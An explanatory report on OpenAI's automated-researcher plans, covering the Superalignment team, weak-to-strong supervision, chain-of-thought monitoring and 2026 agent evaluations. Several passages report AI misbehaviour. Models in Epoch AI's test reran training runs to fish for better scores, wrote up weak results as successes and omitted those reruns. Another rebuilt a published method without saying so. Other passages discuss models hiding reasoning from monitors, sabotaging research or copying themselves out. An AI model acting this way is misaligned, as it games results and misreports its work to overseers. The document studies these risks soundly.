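# OpenAI's plans to build automated AI and alignment researchers

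## 2022 to 2024: the Superalignment team and the automated alignment researcher

OpenAI has twice announced plans to build AI systems that do AI research. In July 2023 it set out to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI about as capable as a human researcher that would work on making AI systems follow human intentions. In October 2025 it set dates for two broader goals, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI dissolved the team behind the 2023 plan after ten months, but the argument for that plan and the objections to it also apply to much of what came later.

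Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend and follow human values. The main method in 2022 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several answers from a model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Further training then makes the first model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This works well on the kinds of tasks models do today. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that people preferred InstructGPT, which was trained this way, to a model 100 times larger that was not. The training used less than 2% of the computing power that went into GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

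RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, even when it is flawed. People can judge a short summary well, but they are much worse at finding every flaw in a large body of code or a scientific paper, so a model trained this way could learn to tell them what they want to hear. As models become more capable, more of their work becomes this hard to check.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help build the next ones, was also a reason to hurry. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and people disagree about how fast it would be. In a fast takeoff, AI would be making AI more capable while only a small number of people worked on making it safe. The podcaster Daniel Filan raised this in 2023 with Jan Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Leike thought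 a fast takeoff reasonably likely and proposed automating the safety work as well, so that AI could do thousands of years' worth of it in a week.

### From a research post to a four-year deadline

Leike had published the idea with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu in OpenAI's August 2022 post on alignment research. Under their plan, OpenAI would keep training models with human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate other models' work, and eventually train models to do alignment research themselves. Nobody knew of a solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought finding one was probably very difficult. So they proposed the more pragmatic step of building and aligning a system that could make faster progress on the problem than people could. Human researchers would spend more and more of their time reviewing its work and less producing their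 own.

They thought this system could be fairly narrow, with human-level ability in the relevant fields and no unrestricted internet access. They also listed the plan's weaknesses, including that a model capable enough to help with alignment research might already be dangerous if it weren't aligned. Critics have raised this objection ever since.

The following July, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. This system would then help align superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, which OpenAI thought could arrive within the decade. The team gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems, which included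 convincing other machine learning and safety researchers that it had solved them. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to the effort, spread over the four years.

Leike told Filan that "secured to date" covered all the compute OpenAI had access to plus everything it had on order. Because the automated researcher was a means to the team's goal, they had to mostly finish it within three years and know within two which techniques would align it. The team had about 20 people, and Leike expected perhaps 30 by the end of 2023. He said that if they missed the goal, they would have to tell the public.

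Leike used "roughly human-level" to mean an uneven system, far better than people at some things and worse at others. He expected it to take over the team's work one type of task at a time. Most of the gain comes late in that process. If people still have to do 10% of the work, a team can get through at most 10 times as much as before. At 1% the limit is 100 times, and at 0.1% it is 1,000 times. This is why Leike aimed to automate 99% or 99.9% of the tasks.

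Engineering would be automated first, which meant writing the code for an experiment, running it and looking at the results. Leike expected the AI industry to automate this anyway, because everyone who builds AI needs it. His own team's job was to automate the decisions specific to alignment, such as which experiment would improve oversight, or what to try next after finishing a paper. He wanted to hand over even these decisions in small pieces. A person can judge a suggested next experiment on the spot, so nobody would have to train the system to pursue a goal over months or years. Dividing the work this way would probably reduce performance somewhat, but an automated researcher used in-house wouldn't have to compete with commercial products. The team had already tried GPT-4 on such tasks and found it not very useful.

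### Training, validation and a stress test

According to Leike, the automated researcher required a model that was smart enough, which he left to others to develop, and a way to get that model to do alignment research honestly and to know that it was doing so. The 2023 plan addressed the second requirement.

The plan began with getting a training signal through scalable oversight, which means using AI to help people judge AI work that they could not judge unaided. In the simplest version, one model writes code, another writes a critique that points to a bug, and the person only has to confirm that the bug is there. OpenAI reported in its 2022 post that such critiques raised the number of flaws people found in summaries by 50% on average. A person with a good critic can then supervise a more capable model, which can become a better critic, and so on.

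A critic trained on human approval could learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. Filan pressed this point, and Leike agreed that it was one of the main things to work out. He proposed measuring the problem by planting a subtle flaw in a good answer and counting how often a person with an AI assistant finds it. Separately, researchers would train a copy of the model to tell flawed answers from sound ones. If that copy detects flaws that the critic never mentions, the model has information that is missing from its critiques. Leike called this difference the discriminator-critique gap, and a large gap would mean that the oversight was missing a lot.

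People cannot look at everything, even with help, so the team also studied whether good behaviour learned on tasks people can check generalises to tasks they can't.

The next step was validation, using tests that the model had not been trained to pass. One was an automated search for situations that provoke bad behaviour. Another was automated interpretability, which uses AI to work out how an AI works internally. OpenAI researchers had already asked GPT-4 to write an explanation of every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model. Leike admitted that the explanations generally weren't very good, and that single neurons were probably the wrong thing to explain. He liked that the method scales, since more compute produces more explanations. He described the whole strategy as a bet on turning compute into alignment.

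Finally, the team would train misaligned models on purpose and see whether its tests caught them. It would give the models harmless secret goals, such as persuading someone to say a certain catchphrase. If researchers had to help a model a great deal before it could lie consistently enough to pass, that would show the tests had some value.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

The team's best-known result concerned generalisation. No one could yet study people supervising a superhuman AI, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a stand-in: a small model supervising a large one. They trained the small model on correct answers and let it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Then they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the ceiling: the best that the large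 model could do. The result is a fraction that they called the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%. The student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, or 60% of the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover 0%.

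Surprisingly, students almost always outperformed the supervisors they were trained to imitate. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the weakest supervisor and the largest student, the figure was only about 25%. The students had been learning some of their supervisors' mistakes, so the team added a training term that rewarded confident predictions even when they contradicted the supervisor's label. This simple change raised the figure to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors, but over 40% when the two models were close in size.

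The third task was predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, which is the reward model's job in RLHF. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Extra training on the text of the answers, without the preferences, added roughly 10 to 20 points. This task was the closest to real alignment work, and it had the worst results. The team also tried a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one, which is a small-scale version of the Superalignment plan. The chain helped on chess, helped a little on language tasks in early trials, and didn't help with reward modelling.

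Burns and his coauthors called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. They gave two reasons why the real problem might be harder. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more easily than the student models in these experiments copied a small model's errors. The test tasks also resembled things people had written about online, so the large models had in effect already seen them done well, which won't be true of superhuman work. The paper mentions another difficulty in a footnote. The researchers could calculate the ceiling and check their methods against it because they had the correct answers, which won't be available for work that no person can judge.

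Later theoretical work supports this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and attributes the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be fairly good, and the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long.

### Whether people could trust the automated researcher

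Filan put the main objection to Leike. A system that can solve alignment has to be smart, creative, able to plan, and very good at thinking about how AI goes wrong, which sounds a lot like the dangerous AI people worry about. If OpenAI manages to align such a system, the system may have no problem left to solve. If OpenAI only thinks it has aligned the system, it has put an untrustworthy system in charge of designing the controls on its successors. Leike himself had considered that such a system could present its results so that people who acted on them would give it more power.

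He replied, in part, that the task was easier than it looked. The team only had to align a system about as smart as its own members, on a limited range of tasks, and that system would then work out how to align the next one. He thought it was an empirical question whether a model would become useful before it became dangerous. Researchers could measure how consistently a model lies, or how well it could copy itself out of the company's computers, and compare that with how useful it is.

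The plan depended mostly on the claim that evaluating research is easier than generating it. Similarly, choosing a good smartphone is easier than making one, checking a solution to a logic puzzle is easier than finding it, and peer review takes less work than the research under review. Leike believed that the same holds for alignment research, and he gave an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually succeed, up from about 60% a year earlier. The probability on a play-money prediction market was 15%, but that was for the harder goal of succeeding within four years.

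The examples are fair, but alignment research is harder to evaluate than smartphones. Leike told Filan that experts disagree about which directions are promising, and that if he paid alignment researchers to label good and bad work, the labels might be wrong. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* addresses this difficulty. Carlsmith points out that when an employer checks an employee's code, the check may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has hidden. Such a check works because the employer usually has other reasons to trust the employee. Those reasons may be missing with an AI, in which case the check on the work itself has to be much stronger.

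Carlsmith thinks the answer depends on the kind of research. Some work, including much research on AI capabilities, can be judged by whether it improves a number. Ordinary science can be checked with experiments and mathematics. What he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy, can be checked by little except people thinking hard, and it has a poor record of reaching agreement. A lot of alignment research is ordinary experimental science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part. The automated experimenters could then do a huge amount of work on oversight, interpretability and detecting deception, which would help people judge the conceptual part.

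He also answers Filan's question about what would be left to solve. A trustworthy AI at the level of top human experts can't be harder to build than a trustworthy superintelligence, so anyone who could build the superintelligence unaided could also build the researcher, and would then have its help. This is right, but it doesn't show that people can build either. Carlsmith thinks there is "a real shot", but also many ways to fail. An AI that secretly pursues its own aims could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas, and a company might not give the work enough time, staff or compute.

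*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, is more pessimistic. It argues that the plan could go badly wrong even if no AI ever schemes. Training for human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents built on the same model will tend to miss the same errors, so agreement among a hundred of their studies may be much weaker evidence than it seems. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, people could deploy a misaligned system that was wrongly judged safe before anyone finds the error.

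Bowkis and colleagues agree with Carlsmith that some research tasks are easy to check, but they doubt that those tasks can settle as much as he thinks, because even a routine safety test involves many small judgements about what to look for and how to interpret the result. They consider scalable oversight and generalisation the most promising remedies, though they regard both as unsolved. OpenAI chose the same two lines of work for its training method in 2023.

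### The end of the team

The Superalignment team did not last long enough to test its plan. In November 2023 Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), Sutskever never came back to work, which left the team without the only leader with the standing to argue for its compute.

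In May 2024 Sutskever announced that he was leaving and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike resigned days later and criticized the company. He wrote that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities for some time, "until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people by that point, and reassigned its members. *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (Holmes) relays the company's explanation that it was moving them into its wider research arm rather than keeping them separate. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing, tight feedback loops, and more attention to models then in development than to theories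 about later ones.

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to the 20%. It drew on an ordinary quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. One of the six, unlike the others, said the trouble began before the November crisis. All six spoke anonymously, but Leike's public complaint supports their account. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

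It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its pledge than whether the team got too little compute, because the pledge was so vague. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team whether the 20% meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. The announcement also promised the compute to aligning superintelligence and said that many teams would contribute, so OpenAI could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. A share of 1–2% is below even 5% a year, so it is consistent with the pledge only if most of the compute was to come later or go to other teams. OpenAI closed the team with more than three of the four years left.

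## 2025: target dates for an AI research intern and an AI researcher

OpenAI announced its second plan on 28 October 2025, seventeen months after it disbanded the Superalignment team. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as chief scientist, shared two internal research goals during a livestream about the company's new corporate structure, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (2025). OpenAI wanted to have AI research interns by September 2026 that could use a lot of compute to meaningfully speed up its researchers, and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could deliver larger research projects on its own.

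Pachocki said the dates might be quite wrong. Altman called them "plausible" but said that OpenAI had missed goals badly before. In a post on X the next day, he wrote that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. He added that OpenAI "may totally fail", a warning that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East included in its report, *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

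Altman preferred this target to the one people usually asked about, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He said the term AGI had become "hugely overloaded". He thought it was more useful to aim for a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and define what that means than to look for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone.

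Neither man gave a probability, but several news outlets reported the target dates as forecasts. Rebecca Bellan's TechCrunch article (2025) was headlined *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* referred to "full-blown AGI researchers" in its headline, although Altman was trying to avoid the term "AGI". At eWeek, Harvey's *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025) widened the goal to original scientific research from start to finish. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* more carefully described plans and aims.

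Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information (2025) called the dates a "very specific prediction" in an article headlined *How Realistic is OpenAI's 2028 Timeline For Automating AI Research Itself?* Palazzolo described an AI that does research to improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, and one reason OpenAI had worked so hard on its models' coding.

### Pachocki's technical grounds

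Pachocki measured progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks a model can do, and said OpenAI's models had reached about five hours. His evidence was that they matched the best human contestants in competitions such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly, partly because of better algorithms and partly because OpenAI would use more compute to train and run its models.

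Pachocki saw the most room for growth in test-time compute, which he called in-context compute. This is the processing a model does while it works on a problem, or roughly how long it thinks. He argued that people should be willing to use entire data centres for a problem as important as a scientific breakthrough. Models were using far less than that, so the amount could still grow by several orders of magnitude.

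A week later, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) made a similar case. In software engineering, AI had gone from doing tasks that take a person a few seconds to doing tasks that take more than an hour, and OpenAI expected it to do tasks of days or weeks soon. The cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" it would make more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It wrote that current systems seemed "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%".

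The 80% figure is OpenAI's impression rather than a measurement. OpenAI based it on the models' success in very hard intellectual competitions, and conceded in the same sentence that the models still had serious weaknesses. Contest problems are also an odd guide to research, because they have a clear statement and a definite way to check the answer, and most research has neither. This may be why Pachocki's figure for contests was five hours while OpenAI's figure for software was only "more than an hour".

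Pachocki addressed this difficulty in an April 2026 podcast, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. He said that if a problem takes a year, what to do on the first day is an open-ended question, even when everyone agrees on what would count as solving it. A model that works for a long time therefore has to judge its own partial progress. He was optimistic about teaching models to do this but called it a research challenge, so the move from five-hour contests to month-long projects depended on a problem OpenAI had not yet solved.

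### What "intern" and "researcher" meant

OpenAI gave few details in the livestream about how the two would differ, saying that the intern would speed people up and the researcher would deliver projects without them. Pachocki said more in an MIT Technology Review article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). The intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days, while the 2028 system would consist of many agents. He pictured that system as "a whole research lab in a data center".

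On the podcast, Pachocki distinguished the intern from the researcher by how long the system works mostly on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. A researcher might give an intern a particular idea for improving a model or for running an evaluation differently. He did not expect a 2026 system to be able to "go solve alignment" if told to.

An intern in this sense does roughly the work that Leike had expected to automate first. People still choose what to try, and by Leike's arithmetic that limits how much the whole team can speed up, no matter how many AI interns it has.

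The podcast's host asked how OpenAI would know that it had reached intern level. Pachocki answered with the distinction above, which is useful, but he didn't specify what score or result would count. That left OpenAI to judge its own success, and in September 2026 it said it had met the goal by its own metrics (Fortune, 2026).

OpenAI also softened its description of the 2028 goal. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. That seems fair, since AI could do a significant fraction of a company's research even if no system could deliver a large project alone. But the same post listed building an automated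 AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals.

### The five safety layers

Pachocki presented the research goals together with a safety plan in five layers, starting with the AI's own motives and working outwards.

- **Value alignment** concerns what the AI fundamentally cares about. Can it keep to high-level principles, and what does it do when its objectives are unclear or in conflict?
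- **Goal alignment** concerns whether it follows instructions and works well with people.
- **Reliability** means that it gets easy tasks right, admits uncertainty on hard ones, and copes with somewhat unfamiliar situations.
- **Adversarial robustness** means that it withstands deliberate attacks, whether from people or from other AIs.
- **Systemic safety** covers protections that do not depend on the AI being clever or well-meaning, such as security and limits on which data and devices it can reach.

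Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a training run faster. An agent with good goal alignment tries to speed up the run itself rather than tamper with the timer. It may then find that switching off a safety log would save an hour, but nobody has told it whether that is allowed. Whether it tries to switch off the log depends on its value alignment. If it does try, systemic safety still helps, as long as the agent has no access to the log.

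Pachocki considered value alignment the most important long-term question for superintelligence. When a system thinks for a very long time about problems at or beyond the edge of human ability, people can't write instructions that cover everything, so they have to rely on the system's principles. He said OpenAI had not solved value alignment.

### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Pachocki singled out the chain of thought as a tool for studying value alignment. This is the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers or acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a separate automated system reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or have someone investigate. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than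 monitoring only what a model does and says.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Pachocki co-wrote with researchers from several rival companies, explains why a model's written reasoning should contain useful information. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a piece of text. Information can get from the upper layers back to the lower ones only through the text that the model has written. A long series of steps, each depending on the last, therefore has to go through the text at some point, much as people write down intermediate results in a long calculation. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and they have often stated their intention to cheat before doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack".

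The method works only if developers do not correct the reasoning they read. If a model in training writes that it will cheat on a test, then cheats, and developers penalise what it wrote, it may learn to stop writing about cheating more easily than it learns to stop cheating. OpenAI's rule is to reward the outcome and not to reward or penalise the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. The Superalignment team had planned its validation tests on the same principle.

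The rule also affects OpenAI's products. ChatGPT shows users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. Pachocki said that if everyone could read the full text, it would become part of the product, and OpenAI would find it very hard not to tidy it up.

Pachocki called the method "somewhat fragile" and said that nobody could guarantee it would work. Korbak and colleagues describe several ways it could fail even if developers follow the rule. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change the reasoning. Developers who use the monitor to find and fix loopholes in their training tasks may, over many training runs, select models whose cheating the monitor misses. Newer designs might let models do long reasoning without writing it down. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) mentions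 that the reasoning can also accidentally leak into the grading. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes five linked conditions that must all hold for monitoring to work.

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can catch it planning to cheat, but finding no such plan is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, because some harmful actions need little reasoning and a model may do some of its reasoning outside the text. This limitation matters for an automated researcher because it would work alone for days and produce far more than people could check. By September 2026, Pachocki (2026) was writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could rely on this kind of monitoring less and less.

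### The 2023 and 2025 plans compared

| | 2023 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| The system's job | Research on aligning superintelligence | AI research in general, first as an assistant and later on its own |
| Deadline | July 2027 for the core problems of alignment; Leike wanted the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026 | September 2026 for the intern, March 2028 for the researcher |
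| Resources | 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and a team of about 25 | Hundreds of thousands of GPUs for the intern; the main focus of OpenAI's research programme |
| Place of alignment | The purpose of the system | One use for the system, and a safety requirement for building it |

On Leike's schedule, OpenAI would have had a roughly human-level alignment researcher at about the time it now hoped to have an intern. The 2025 plan set the target for an AI researcher, the more comparable system, almost two years later. But the 2025 plan had far more backing. Altman called the two goals the "core thrust" of OpenAI's research and said the company had committed about $1.4 trillion over many years to computing infrastructure for all its work.

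One could read the change as demoting alignment from the project's purpose to a by-product, and the livestream partly supports this reading. Pachocki introduced the goals by asking what AI systems that speed up the development of future AI would look like, and how they could help "research like alignment". Neither speaker reserved any compute for alignment. The 2025 goals covered the engineering that Leike had expected the industry to automate anyway, but included no commitments on the decisions specific to alignment. Pachocki later gave a competitive motive as well, writing in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI was directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier.

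OpenAI believes an AI researcher can also be an alignment researcher. Altman and Pachocki argued in June 2026 that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people won't make enough progress on it without AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes. Pachocki added in September that the main advances in alignment had come with general progress in AI. Chain-of-thought monitoring, for example, became possible only with reasoning models. He also said OpenAI was holding back from extra work on mathematics partly because automated alignment research was more urgent.

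"By-product" is therefore too strong, at least for what OpenAI was saying by 2026. The argument about ability is also sound, since a system that can run experiments on capabilities can probably run them on alignment too. But how much alignment work the system does also depends on how much compute OpenAI gives it. The Superalignment team struggled to get chips despite a public pledge of compute, and OpenAI made no new pledge in 2025.

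An automated researcher may also speed up capabilities research before it speeds up alignment research. Pachocki acknowledges that current training methods improve easily measured skills faster than skills that are hard to measure. The system would therefore probably get good at raising benchmark scores before it got good at the parts of alignment that have no score, unless OpenAI deliberately corrected for this.

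In *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, and that safety research could inform whether the whole field should slow down as it got closer to recursive self-improvement. It also asked the leading AI companies to agree on shared safety principles and to report on AI's effects. It wanted little new regulation for AI at about the level of late 2025, and expected to work closely with several governments on superintelligence. It did not say what evidence would make OpenAI itself slow down.

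## 2026: the research intern goal and the evidence that it was met

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had met the first of its two goals, building an automated research intern. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), includes extensive internal data and an appendix on methods.

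This differs from the wording of October 2025, when OpenAI wanted interns that would use a lot of compute to meaningfully speed up its researchers. The new definition concerns what the system can do rather than its effect on people's work, and it mentions neither speed nor compute. Pachocki had described the intern in much the same way earlier in the year, so the definition wasn't invented at the last minute. But it is easier to satisfy. It includes no success rate, so a system that sometimes completes a task of a few days "can" do such tasks, however often it fails. OpenAI also measured whether the goal was met, having set and defined it itself.

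### What OpenAI measured in September

According to the September figures, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents in January. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. "Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

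OpenAI also compared how long agents ran with how long people worked, counting eight hours of running time as one agent-workday. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. The ratio doesn't measure what the agents achieve, since anyone who works for eight hours while three agents run alongside has a ratio of 3.

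AI agents can run for longer and spend more without producing better research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, in which two AI models used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time trying to invent a better training method. When they got stuck, they reran almost identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. The reruns did not improve the methods, but at OpenAI they would have added to agents' running time and spending, and probably to the count of experiments.

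The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI pointed out that its compute had also grown a lot, which could have let people run more experiments even without Codex.

Some of the less formal evidence is more convincing. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Researchers had apparently started asking agents instead of colleagues, at least for help with troubleshooting.

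OpenAI also sorted the agents' output using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, which fall into six groups: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and it grew after that. Technical help and the monitoring of training runs also grew noticeably. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the output, and people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

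Agents' success rates are the figures closest to the definition. OpenAI grouped the tasks that researchers gave to agents by how long they would take a person, and had an AI classifier judge the outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks had needed a person to correct or redirect the agent at least once.

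OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This is a reasonable way to avoid guessing, but it probably excludes a good deal of open-ended research, where people often can't tell for some time whether an idea has worked. The results also don't fully match the definition, because a task of four to eight hours is at most one working day, and OpenAI's text gives no success rate for tasks that take a few days.

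### The November follow-up

OpenAI published more data on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), whose title refers to how uneven agents' abilities are. This time OpenAI estimated how often agents finished a task with no human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

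That is a big improvement in seven months, but OpenAI warned that it does not come only from better models, because researchers may have changed what they assign. The rate would rise even with the same model if researchers gave agents more of the jobs they had learned agents do well, and it would understate the improvement if they assigned harder jobs. OpenAI had also changed its method for this comparison, so the November rates aren't directly comparable with the September ones.

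Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The TechRadar article *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the second result as a 75% failure rate. That description is too strong, because the other 75% can include tasks that an agent completed after a person stepped in.

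The median researcher's daily spending kept rising, reaching $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. At the 90th percentile, it more than doubled to $23,000. Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that rate on a trend fitted to the spending data. OpenAI said that part of the increase could come from a shift to more expensive models or from changes in how the models behave.

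OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its staff. Nobody had to give anything up, and people can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Still, teams at OpenAI compete for compute, as the Superalignment team found. The survey is also the most direct evidence OpenAI has offered that it met the goal as worded in 2025, which was for interns to speed up its researchers.

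### Whole research projects

Some outside researchers have given agents a much bigger job than OpenAI's definition of an intern requires. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) chose two AI papers that had not yet been released, so that agents could not have seen the answers in training or looked them up online. They asked the papers' authors to write down their main research questions, then gave agents the questions, thousands of dollars for model use and computing, and six days to produce a paper. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

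The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to find out why. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The AI reviewers they had access to raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later, and the agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

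Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Several of the researchers are well-known sceptics about recursive self-improvement. They acknowledge this, and they recruited collaborators who disagree with them. Not all of these collaborators accepted the explanation that the agents lacked creativity. Some thought the agents had got stuck on their early conclusions and couldn't make good use of feedback.

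Epoch AI's test produced a score, so the result did not depend on reviewers' taste. Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Each model had to invent a post-training technique (a way to improve a model after its main training) that beat a strong existing method. For comparison, Epoch used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it.

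On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch corrected for this and counted only the gain from the method itself. Fable 5's method achieved no real improvement. Both models still wrote up their work as a success. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left out its own. Epoch's staff had to check everything, which takes away much of the benefit of automating the work.

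Newer models did better, but this is less interesting because GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the paper in training. It got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the agents had trouble making the idea work even when they had it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical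 arguments, a task close to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research.

Models do better on a mix of everyday work tasks. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, from graphic design to planning research projects, and held them to the standard they expect of people. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In a similar but smaller exercise that a colleague ran earlier, AI failed every task.

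### Measuring the speed-up

None of these tests measures whether agents make human researchers faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study that comes closer. METR asked every participant to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run as fast as possible. It gave each person eight hours of active working time and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

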